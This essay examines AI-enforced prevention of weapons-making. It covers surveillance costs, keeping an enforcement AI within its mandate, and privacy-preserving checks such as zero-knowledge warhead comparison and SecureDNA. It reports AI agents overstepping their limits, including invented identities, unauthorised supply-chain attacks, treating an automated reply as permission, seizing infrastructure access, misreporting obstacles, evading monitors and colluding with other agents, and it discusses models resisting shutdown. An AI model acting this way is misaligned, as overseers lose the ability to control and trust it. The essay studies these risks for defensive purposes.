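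This could help a great deal against individuals and small groups. It would help less against governments, which could keep their weapons plants outside the AI's control or order the AI to serve them. Software errors would also have physical effects. A false alarm that now delays one parcel could halt a fertiliser plant just before the sowing season. An AI with that much control over production could also make weapons itself.

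### What worldwide coverage would cost

Bostrom wrote in 2019 that if the cost of his High-tech Panopticon fell to about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. For 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, or about 0.95 per cent of world output in 2026, which is a little over $120 trillion at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, world output is around $215 trillion and the share is just over half a per cent.

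In 2019 the claim held only at purchasing power parity. At market exchange rates, $140 for each of the 7.8 billion people then alive came to about 1.2 per cent of world GDP. Economic growth has since lowered that share, but adjusting the $140 for American inflation gives about $180, which brings the share back up to 1.2 per cent.

The right exchange rate depends on what the money buys. Local staff cost less in a poor country, but cameras and chips cost about the same everywhere. Where output per person is $1,000 a year, the average cost of $140 per person would be 14 per cent of output, so rich countries would have to pay for much of the system.

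Staff to review alarms need not be the largest expense. Suppose the software wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people every day, or 8.2 million, and an officer spends ten minutes on each. If each officer works 1,700 hours and costs an average of $20,000 a year, the world would need about 290,000 officers, at less than a dollar a year per person covered. But if the software flagged 10 per cent of people a day, the cost would rise a hundredfold to about $72 per person, half of Bostrom's figure.

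Fast response on the ground costs more. A team that travels at an effective 40 km/h and must arrive within half an hour can cover a circle with a radius of 20 km. Covering all land outside Antarctica would take at least 107,000 bases. If each base had 25 staff, to keep a few people on duty at all hours, the total would be about 2.7 million people and $54 billion a year in wages. Halving the response time halves the radius, which quadruples the number of bases to about 430,000. In practice, planners would leave the deserts thinly covered, and people plotting to build weapons might notice the thin coverage there.

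These costs are not outlandish compared with military spending, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at $2.7 trillion in 2024, but they are enormous compared with what governments now spend on checking for weapons. The IAEA spends roughly €160 million a year on nuclear verification, and the OPCW's total budget is a little over €80 million, so $1.15 trillion is about four thousand times the two combined. IAEA (2025) puts the cost of monitoring Iran under the Additional Protocol and the 2015 nuclear deal at €10.4 million a year.

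The IAEA's verification budget comes to a little over €50,000 for each of its nearly 3,000 field checks, including the cost of laboratories and headquarters. At that price, the Panopticon's $1.15 trillion budget would buy about 18 million checks a year. By comparison, the OPCW plans 200 industrial inspections. A government with even a hundredth of the Panopticon's budget could inspect every declared chemical plant and many biological laboratories several times a year, without requiring anyone to wear a camera.

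The larger system could still be worth the money if the danger is as great as Bostrom fears. His threshold for devastation includes a halving of world GDP for ten years, a loss of about five years' output. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year would break even if it cut the annual chance of such a collapse by 0.2 percentage points, or one in 500. This calculation leaves out the deaths, which would justify spending more, and the loss of privacy, which would justify spending less.

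### Places outside its reach

Money would not buy access to a country that refuses it. North Korea has about 26 million people, or 0.3 per cent of the world's population. If the 8,200 potential attackers of the worst case were spread evenly, 26 would live there. A system guarding against a weapon that kills everyone must miss fewer than one. Few private North Koreans could build a laboratory without their own police noticing, so this overstates the danger from individuals, and their government is a bigger worry.

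Military sites would be hard to monitor even in countries that cooperate. The standard safeguards agreement allows a state to withdraw nuclear material from inspection while its navy uses it as submarine fuel. Armies also have lawful secrets, such as the weak points of their own defences, and would resist an AI that watched everything to find a banned weapon. Nuclear-armed states would be very unlikely to let a foreign system count their warheads without some assurance about where the data went.

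Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack. A government with something to hide could use that argument as an excuse, but an innocent one could also make it, because accurate information about a site's location helps anyone planning to bomb it. Every state would have a reason to keep out an enforcement AI that both inspected sites and ordered strikes on them.

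The danger may be greatest before such a system is in use. Peterson and colleagues discuss this problem for their active shield, a network of machines that watch one another and are meant to defend against advanced nanotechnology. Engineers could simulate both the weapons and the shield long before anyone could build them. This "design-ahead" window gives rivals time to agree on a shared, openly published design that they would all switch on at once. But each rival could also see how close the others were to building, and whoever could build first could attack before the shared shield exists.

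They call this a "Hobbesian Trap", in which fear of an attack is enough to cause one even if nobody wants a war. Suppose a government believes that suffering a first strike would be twenty times as bad as launching one. If launching one would remove the threat, it looks worthwhile as soon as the government puts the chance of being attacked above 5 per cent. The rival can make the same calculation, and because both sides know this, each thinks the other is more likely to attack. Peterson and colleagues "see no simple answer".

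The trap applies to an enforcement AI if the system would let its owner disarm everyone else. A government that expected a rival to have such a system within a year might prefer to bomb the rival's data centres now. Governments could avoid this by switching on a shared system at the same time, but each would have to believe that the others had not already switched on a private one. More limited measures carry much less of this risk. A country that makes its DNA suppliers screen orders gains no power to disarm its neighbours, so they have no reason to attack before the screening starts.

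## Keeping an enforcement AI within its mandate

Governments would share an enforcement AI only if they expected it to do its job and nothing more. This is hard to guarantee when the job is to prevent weapon-making, because the job never ends. The AI can never confirm that nobody anywhere is working on a weapon.

### Why a prevention goal expands

The argument that such a goal would expand comes from writing about very capable AI in general, and Bostrom gives a full version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Applied to weapons, the argument starts with an AI that always chooses the action that most reduces the chance of somebody making one. That chance never reaches zero, because a sensor may be faulty or a search may overlook a room. More cameras, computing power and control over people would nearly always reduce it a little further. Bostrom points out that resources like these help with almost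 any final goal, so AIs with very different goals would have reason to acquire them.

The same reasoning applies to the off switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An enforcement AI could resist being switched off or given a different goal because it calculates that it would then prevent fewer weapons, even if it has no survival instinct.

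The last premise is that the AI's only goal is to reduce risk. If the goal does not mention privacy or consent, then even a tiny reduction in risk counts as an improvement, however much of either is given up. Taken literally, the goal would be best met if there were no people left to build weapons.

Some of these premises hold for any enforcer. A police chief also knows she can't rule out every plot and that more surveillance would help. But she doesn't bug every home, because she cares about other things, has a limited budget and answers to a court. The alarming conclusion follows only if the enforcer maximises a single quantity and is powerful enough to get its way.

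Today's language models do not fit that description well, because their developers train them to respect many considerations at once. But developers also reward them for completing tasks. An authority could recreate the problem by judging its enforcement AI on one statistic, such as the number of weapons missed.

### A suspected workshop in a block of flats

Suppose a tenant in a block of 40 flats has ordered unusual chemicals, and a sensor in the drains has detected a faint trace of one of them. The AI estimates a 5 per cent chance of a weapons workshop. Searching the tenant's flat would reduce the chance of an undetected workshop to 0.5 per cent. Searching all 40 flats would reduce it to 0.05 per cent, and watching every resident permanently would reduce it to 0.005 per cent. An AI whose only goal was to minimise the risk would do all three, then search and watch the building next door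 as well.

**A bounded target.** Yudkowsky proposed a "task-directed" AI, which receives orders it can complete with limited effort. In the example of the flats, the order might be to bring the risk below 1 per cent and stop. The AI would search one flat and leave the other 39 alone. In a country with 10,000 such cases a year, this would leave about 50 workshops undiscovered. Searching every flat would have found 45 of them.

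The bound also doesn't limit the AI's methods or effort. Permanent surveillance of the whole building would meet the target too, so the AI needs a separate reason to choose the mildest method. Bostrom adds that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might keep counting them for ever, because it could never be certain of the total. An AI that maximised its confidence that the risk was below 1 per cent might never stop searching, so the order would also have to limit time and effort. Yudkowsky called building a task-directed AI "insanely difficult", and Peterson and colleagues agree.

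Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" (2016) makes an AI's behavior milder by changing how it chooses actions. The AI ranks the actions that police officers might ordinarily take and picks one at random from the best tenth. If officers would do something disastrous in one case in a million, the AI would do it in at most one in 100,000, because narrowing the choice to a tenth can multiply the rate by no more than ten. But the AI would rarely find a plan that no officer would have thought of, and finding such plans may have been a large part of the reason for building it.

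**Penalties for side effects.** Designers could also subtract a penalty from the AI's score:

**score = reduction in risk − λ × side effects**

The number λ sets how much a side effect matters. With a suitable λ, the AI would not cut the building's power, because a resident has a dialysis machine. In 2020, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a measure that penalises changes in the AI's own ability to pursue other goals. It would penalise the AI for taking control of the building's locks, even if the AI never locked anybody in.

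The AI will ignore the penalty if λ is too low and do nothing if it is too high. The designers also have to decide what counts as a side effect. If the workshop is real and an attack would have killed 200 people, their survival is a large change from what would have happened had the AI stayed idle, so a crude measure would penalise it. It would also penalise evacuating the building, so the AI might hesitate when it most needed to act quickly.

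**Permission before acting.** An AI that is unsure what people want can have a reason to ask them. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper that Russell co-wrote, shows this with a simple model. If *U* is the value of an action to people, and the AI does not know *U*, then:

**value of acting at once = E[U], and value of asking first = E[max(U, 0)]**

E means the average over everything the AI considers possible. Asking the human is never worse than deciding alone if the human knows the truth and vetoes only harmful actions. Suppose raiding a real workshop gains 100 points and raiding an innocent tenant loses 4. With a 5 per cent chance of a workshop, an immediate raid is worth 5 − 3.8 = 1.2 points on average. Asking a human officer first is worth 5 points on average, because the officer stops the mistaken raids.

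This incentive disappears if the officer is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time, because the AI then does better by raiding without asking. It also disappears if the AI is certain about the tenant. The 2017 model assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows, but an enforcement AI might have read years of purchase records that the officer has never seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops that assumption and finds that even an AI assisting perfectly rational humans sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

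The World Economic Forum's *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016) describes another approach, a framework in which people can interrupt an AI repeatedly without teaching it to prevent or provoke the interruptions. Enforcing permission from outside the AI would still be prudent, for example with a door that opens only to the officer's key.

Getting permission takes time. If the tenant needs four more hours to finish the weapon and the officer takes six to decide whether to approve a raid, the raid comes too late. The authority could let the AI take small, reversible steps in the meantime, such as holding back the tenant's next parcel.

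OpenAI (2026) measured the effect of a permission rule in simulated office work, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and many opportunities to do harm. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8 per cent of tests without the rule and 8.0 per cent with it. The rule made much less difference for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which caused fewer unintended outcomes to begin with. Its rate fell from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

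**Narrow detectors and human decisions.** The most restrictive design gives no machine the goal of preventing weapons from being built. One program reads the drain sensor and reports a number. Another compares orders with a list of chemicals. A detective uses both results to decide whether to visit. Neither program controls a door or gets a better score if the city installs more cameras.

The detective can handle only a limited number of cases a week, and she may never connect the order with the drain, much as the Japanese police failed to connect the clues about Aum Shinrikyo. But a mistake in one program does much less damage, because at worst it sends her to the wrong flat. An authority would be wise to start with this design and give the programs more freedom only where she has proved too slow.

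### When the guard becomes the weapon

A system able to overpower weapon-makers everywhere could overpower other people too. Even if the people officially in charge never misused it, it would be dangerous if it made a mistake or if somebody stole it or took it over.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The software needed deep access to each computer to protect it, and that access made the error so damaging. An enforcement AI with the power to halt laboratories and chemical plants would have even deeper access, and its errors could be harder to reverse because a chemical plant is harder to restart than a computer.

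A thief who copied only the AI's software might learn what the system fails to detect, which would help a weapons project stay hidden, but he would not gain control of its cameras and drones. A takeover of the running system is worse, because the intruder can give it orders and its operators may not notice.

Peterson and colleagues argue that rules enforced by software are only as secure as the computers that run it. They say attackers can currently break in most easily through the operating system. Engineers have known most of the techniques for building much safer operating systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but adopting them would mean rebuilding a multi-trillion-dollar collection of existing software. They consider seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security, the best example of a secure design, but the proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers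 described. A new enforcement AI could run on such a core, but it would have to connect to thousands of older machines that do not.

AI is also making it cheaper to break into computer networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a well-defended imitation of a company network and told AI agents to gain control of its research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168.

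A real enforcement system might be harder to compromise. The test network had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But an enforcement AI would be a far more valuable target than the imaginary company, and an attacker might spend millions on attacking it.

The AI itself could also be the intruder. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure during internal testing, and staff did not notice immediately. OpenAI now plans for both malicious users of its most capable models and unauthorised actions by the models themselves.

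Engineers could limit the damage by splitting the system's authority so that no single account can both raise an alarm and send a drone. They could also cap the number of machines the system can shut down in an hour without fresh approval. The cap would slow the response to a large coordinated plot, but it would also prevent a thief or a bad update from stopping every factory in the country within a few hours.

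### Do current agents stay within their instructions?

Researchers have tested whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, stay within the limits people set. In July 2026 AISI ran one security exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

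AISI found no resulting harm, and some of the test conditions made overstepping more likely. The testers had switched off safety filters, allowed internet access and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. In others, agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to solve it as intended.

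In September, AISI reported on simulations based on this kind of behaviour. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state the limits explicitly. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A permission rule for an enforcement AI would therefore have to require an answer from a real person and count silence or a vague reply as a refusal.

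OpenAI's own tests mostly point the other way. The table compares the two models.

| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an out-of-scope attack in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked off-limits systems planted near a very hard task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by a second, supervising AI | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
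| Seriously overstepped in simulated coding work at OpenAI | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Both sets of results could be right. AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, and Astra is much more skilled. OpenAI trained Astra to avoid cheating and unauthorised actions, and that training may work better in some situations than in others. Astra may also have recognised the tests. A model that recognises a simulation might attack because nobody can get hurt, or behave well because somebody is watching, so recognising the tests could bias the results in either direction.

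The coding figures come from 54,218 real tasks that OpenAI partly replayed with each model. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. In one case, somebody asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a secret key and used it to read the company's messages. It also gave an automated helper broader permissions than it needed. If an enforcement AI handled a million cases a day and overstepped at Astra's rate, it would do so about 630 times a day. Its work would be very different from coding, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

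In September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the developers had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unauthorised behaviour. An authority would face the same choice, since it would want an AI detective that keeps working on difficult cases.

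GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and was better in some tests at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes similar scores as a sign that the problem is getting worse.

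People also respond slowly when an agent oversteps. Mint describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly two and a half hours. An enforcement AI that can act in under a second would need automatic limits that take effect before anyone reads an alert.

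OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet fully rely on its models to behave well during research, so it trains them without live internet access. An enforcement AI could not work under that restriction, because it would need to communicate with sensors, suppliers and the police.

### The case for optimism

Early writers worried about a machine that would carry out an order literally and ignore everything its owner had left unsaid. Present models are far better than that. Told to keep a block of flats safe, a current model would understand without further explanation that it should not evict the tenants. The great majority of AISI's 122 runs went as intended, and the agents that overstepped were trying to complete the assigned exercise. OpenAI has a separate category for actions that form part of a broader harmful plan, and neither model received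 such a flag in the coding test. (The test replayed only the last turn of each task, though, which is probably too short to reveal a plan that unfolds over weeks.)

This is evidence against the idea of a single-minded maximiser, but the AISI incident shows that an agent can exceed its authority without being one. AISI sees good reason to believe that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. "Never miss a weapon" is such a task. An authority could reduce the pressure by giving its AI jobs it can finish, such as checking one laboratory's records for one month, and by accepting "I could not tell" as an answer.

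Optimists also want to divide the work among many AIs. Peterson and colleagues argue that if designers can constrain one very powerful AI well enough to make it safe, they should use that ability to prevent any single AI from dominating. Peterson's group would prefer many limited systems that serve different people and check each other, as institutions do now.

AI systems that are supposed to check each other may cooperate instead. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. In AISI's July exercise, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to a message board full of improper instructions, the model followed them in 52 per cent of tests. GPT-6 Astra followed none, so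 developers may be able to train this behaviour away.

Using models from different developers would make cooperation between them less likely but would not rule it out. Limiting what each system can physically do is safer. If the program that reads the drain sensor has no connection to the building's locks, it can't open a door, whatever another AI tells it.

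## Monitoring that reveals only what is forbidden

A program that reads a building's drain sensor can invade the tenants' privacy even if it can't open their doors, because sewage contains traces of medicines and illegal drugs as well as weapon ingredients. How far a monitoring system intrudes depends on what it collects, who or what sees the data, how long anyone keeps them, and what happens after the system flags something. With the same sensor, one city might send every reading to the police, who store it for years, while another might tell a detective only that a reading has passed an agreed limit, and delete the rest.

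Preventive policing threatens privacy more than ordinary detective work does, because there is no crime yet to narrow the search. An enforcement AI must collect records about many people who will never plan a crime. It must also keep those records long enough to connect purchases made months apart.

### Three styles of monitoring

Peterson and colleagues distinguish three styles of monitoring. In top-down surveillance, the authorities watch everyone else, which tends to lead to abuse. Under mutual visibility, which David Brin advocated in *The Transparent Society* (1998), citizens can watch the authorities too. Peterson's group thinks this could limit abuse but would destroy privacy. They prefer a decentralised network of automatic monitors that disclose nothing to humans until the data meet clear criteria agreed in advance, known as a tripwire. They admit it would be difficult to build.

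The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Brin's proposal in 2008 because being able to watch each other does not make people equally powerful. A police officer who checks your identity card can arrest you, but you gain no similar power by checking his. Letting everyone watch everyone would also be risky in biology, because a public video feed from a vaccine laboratory could teach an attacker how to handle dangerous microbes.

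Peterson and colleagues give ThinThread as an example of a tripwire. William Binney started it as a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. It filtered communications and automatically encrypted data about individuals. Analysts could decrypt someone's data only if a judge found probable cause to connect that person with serious crime. Peterson and colleagues write that the NSA cancelled ThinThread just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections.

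The Baltimore Sun gave a similar account in 2006, citing intelligence officials. But much of the public account comes from Binney and other supporters of the programme, and the Pentagon heavily redacted its own review before releasing it, so outsiders cannot judge how well ThinThread worked. Encryption also did not make the programme clearly legal. A leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general describes a 1999 proposal to trace contacts through American telephone numbers that analysts could not see. The Justice Department replied that this would still be electronic surveillance and that the law did not allow it.

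### Searches that find only contraband

American courts have considered a simpler tripwire, the police dog. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. In *United States v. Place* (1983), drug agents in New York held a passenger's luggage for 90 minutes before a dog sniffed it. The Supreme Court said that the sniff itself was not a search, because it didn't require opening the bags and revealed only whether they contained illegal drugs. The passenger still won, because the agents had kept his luggage too long.

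*Illinois v. Caballes* (2005) applied the same reasoning to a dog sniff of a car that police had stopped for speeding. The majority held that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in contraband, so a search that reveals only contraband doesn't infringe any privacy that the law protects. Justice David Souter dissented because dogs make mistakes. He cited tests in which they gave false alarms between 12.5 and 60 per cent of the time. After a false alarm, the police search somebody's lawful belongings.

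Homes receive more protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house from the street to look for heat from lamps used to grow cannabis. The court ruled that this was a search, partly because the camera could also reveal lawful activity, such as when somebody took a bath. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it ruled that bringing a drug dog onto a porch was a search too. That decision rested on the officers' uninvited entry, so it does not settle whether police could use a sensor that detected drugs from the pavement.

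A detector that responded only to separated plutonium would be like an ideal drug-sniffing dog, one that reacts only to contraband, because hardly any private person has a lawful reason to keep plutonium at home. Real radiation detectors also pick up some patients who have been given radioactive drugs, so an alarm can reveal an illness. A chlorine sensor is more like the thermal camera, because most of what it detects is lawful.

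In 2019 the Supreme Court of Colorado ruled that police need probable cause before using a dog trained to detect cannabis, because adults there may possess small amounts and the dog can therefore reveal something lawful. The general purpose criterion makes this problem worse for weapon ingredients. To recognise that a drum of chemicals is forbidden, a monitor might have to examine the owner's correspondence and plans, which a contraband-only search is supposed to leave alone.

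### Comparing warheads without seeing them

Nuclear disarmament poses a different privacy problem. If a state promises to dismantle 100 warheads, inspectors need to know that it hasn't handed over dummies, but the state will not let them see how a real one works. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly relied on counting missiles and bombers instead.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) explains its solution with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals match, the bags almost certainly held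 the same number, but Bob can't tell how many marbles came from the bags. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), in the journal *Nature*, developed the idea using computer simulations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, then tested it in a laboratory. An inspection would have four steps:

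1. The inspector chooses a reference warhead that she trusts, perhaps from a missile in active service.
2. The owner privately exposes sets of detectors to neutrons, so that each set records a "negative" of the warhead's neutron image. A detector receives more neutrons in advance where the warhead would let fewer through.
3. The inspector randomly decides which set of detectors to place behind the reference warhead and which to place behind the item under inspection.
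4. A source fires neutrons through each object. If the objects match, the image and its negative add up to the same agreed total in every detector, apart from random noise, and the inspector learns nothing about the design.

The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. They have no electronics for either side to tamper with.

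An owner could try to cheat by presenting a fake warhead and a negative made to match the fake. But he cannot know which detectors the inspector will put behind it. If she puts the fake's negative behind the real warhead, neither total comes out right. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. For *n* objects, including the reference, Philippe and colleagues give an upper limit on a cheat's chance of escaping detection in one round:

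**chance of escape = 1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)**

Here β is the chance that a mismatched object and negative pass the test. With ten objects and a β of 10 per cent, a cheat has at most a 19 per cent chance of escaping detection, and the inspector can reduce that chance by repeating the test.

The experiment used patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. The matching pattern gave a flat result, as intended, and three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly. The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was harder to detect, since random noise would make a genuine object look at least that different about 1.3 per cent of the time. The experiment used only one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so the results do not show how well the method would detect a subtle change in a real warhead.

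The method also requires trust that the reference warhead is genuine, that nobody swaps it on the way to the test, and that the inspector can do nothing but count bubbles. If an object fails, the uneven result reveals something about how it differs from the reference. This helps deter cheating, but an honest owner who prepared the wrong negative could also give away secrets.

Many other proposals rely on an information barrier, which is electronic equipment that measures the secret design but shows the inspector only a green or red light. The inspector may suspect that the owner has rigged the light, while the owner may suspect that the equipment stores his secrets. Neither can easily check a chip with millions of microscopic components. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier built without such chips.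 It has about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal.

Their device counts neutrons only in time windows that both sides have agreed on. They used it to compare plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead part, with depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness sits in the beam so that the inspector can't work backwards from the counts to the design. The researchers acknowledge that somebody could still substitute a rigged component, and they have not worked out how to check the detector, power supply and cables.

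Letting each side examine spare equipment would help. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) suggests that the inspectors supply several copies of the instrument and let the warhead's owner take apart all but two. The system's designers aim to protect most of the useful information, which may be enough for a treaty, but they don't claim that the system is zero-knowledge.

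None of these checks needs AI. A large AI model would be much harder to inspect than 500 parts, because it runs on chips with billions of transistors and nobody can reliably read its reasoning from its internal numbers. The warhead checks also need a genuine warhead for comparison, and a search for hidden workshops has no equivalent.

### Screening DNA orders without reading them

DNA screening has two secrets to protect. A customer's sequence may be commercially valuable, and a complete list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how SecureDNA checks one against the other without revealing either:

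1. Software at the DNA supplier cuts the order into short overlapping pieces and disguises each with a random number.
2. Several separate computers, called keyservers, each hold part of a secret key. They apply the key to the disguised pieces without being able to read them. The supplier's software then removes the random number, leaving a fingerprint of each piece.
3. The supplier sends the fingerprints to a database, which holds fingerprints of dangerous sequences made with the same key. Identical pieces have identical fingerprints.
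4. The database replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied", and adds a signed and dated record of the check.

The secret key is essential because the pieces are short and DNA has only four letters. If the system didn't use a key, an intruder could fingerprint huge numbers of possible sequences and see which ones matched. The keyservers limit how many fingerprints anyone can make. In one arrangement Baum and colleagues describe, three of five keyservers must cooperate, and the parts of the key change regularly. A thief would have to break into three keyservers before the next change, and the service would keep working if two failed.

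The keyservers receive no information about the sequence. If the order is harmless, the database can detect only the sequence's length and perhaps whether the order shares pieces with others. If the order is dangerous, the database can also detect which of its entries matched.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 67 million letters of DNA made by suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41 per cent of the sequences. The researchers count none of these denials as random false alarms, because every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. But these were real orders, and many of the customers were probably doing lawful research.

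SecureDNA gives these customers electronic exemptions. A laboratory's biosafety officer can sign one for the pathogens the laboratory has permission to study, and the system then accepts its orders for them. When a researcher uses the exemption, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department, so the researcher gives up some privacy to obtain dangerous DNA. The cryptography doesn't solve the dual-use problem, because people still judge the laboratory's purpose in advance.

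The signed record shows that the supplier had certain fingerprints checked against a particular version of the database, but not that the supplier made only the DNA it submitted. A supplier with unlocked equipment can skip the check entirely. Customers must also trust a list they cannot read. Scientists can even add a new hazard without the operators of the keyservers or database learning what it is. This secrecy makes the list hard to steal, but an improper entry would also be hard to notice.

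### One bit from a laboratory

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a general way to design such systems. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. The paper notes that useful information often comes bundled with private information. For example, a video that shows whether a suspect entered a room also shows everyone else who did.

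Suppose an AI monitors a vaccine laboratory through cameras, door logs and freezer records. Once a day it sends a regulator a single bit, 0 for "nothing found" or 1 for "please investigate". The table applies Trask and colleagues' five components to this case.

| Component | In the laboratory | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Video and records stay on a sealed computer in the building | Somebody copies the footage |
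| Output privacy | The regulator receives only the daily bit | Somebody keeps changing the question that the bit answers |
| Input verification | Cameras and instruments sign their data electronically | Forbidden work takes place in an unmonitored room |
| Output verification | An auditor confirms that the agreed software produced the bit | The agreed software misjudges the research |
| Flow governance | The laboratory, the regulator and a court must all approve any change to the rule | One authority gains control over all three |

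Revealing a single bit at a time can still expose secrets, because 20 yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a list of a million. A regulator who could choose a new question every day could identify a secret ingredient from such a list in under three weeks. The question therefore has to stay fixed, or at least be difficult to change.

An AI would have an advantage over a human inspector because the laboratory could erase its working memory once it had sent its one-bit answer, whereas a human cannot forget a trade secret after seeing it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which considers treaties on AI itself, describes AI-enabled checks as under-explored. It says they could allow zero-knowledge review of sensitive information but would require favourable developments in AI's capabilities and safety. The laboratory would need to know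 that the AI had no hidden way to send out the laboratory's secrets, and the regulator would need to know that the laboratory had not tampered with the AI.

The bit also gives the regulator no way to judge whether the AI is right. A regulator who receives only a "1" cannot tell whether the AI has found an unexplained culture of a deadly virus or a mislabelled freezer. She needs to see some of the evidence, and each piece she sees reduces the privacy that the system was built to protect.

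### After the flag

Once the system flags someone, they lose most of the protection, because a person has to look at the footage or the order. Plotters are so rare that nearly everyone flagged will be innocent. Releasing evidence in stages would limit the harm. The regulator might first ask the laboratory about one freezer, then request that day's door log, and need a judge's permission for any video. In an emergency, the regulator could skip a stage, and a court would review the decision afterwards.

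A government could also secretly expand what the monitoring looks for. It could change software that detects nerve agents to look for abortion pills or banned pamphlets, using the same cameras and encryption. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are morally neutral and that one must always ask who an information flow is "ideal" for.

Apple faced this objection in August 2021, when it announced that iPhones would check photographs against fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. The system was a tripwire, since Apple's staff could examine the matching pictures only after about 30 matches. Critics said that governments would demand that Apple add other pictures. Apple promised to refuse, and to use only fingerprints supplied by at least two child safety organisations in different countries. It abandoned the plan in December 2022 before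 putting it into use, so the promise was never tested.

A complete list of dangerous DNA is too useful to attackers to publish, even though publishing it would be the simplest safeguard. An authority could instead publish the categories and the number of entries, and let independent biologists inspect a random sample in confidence. If the list grew suddenly, or the sample included a harmless gene, outsiders would at least have a reason to question it.

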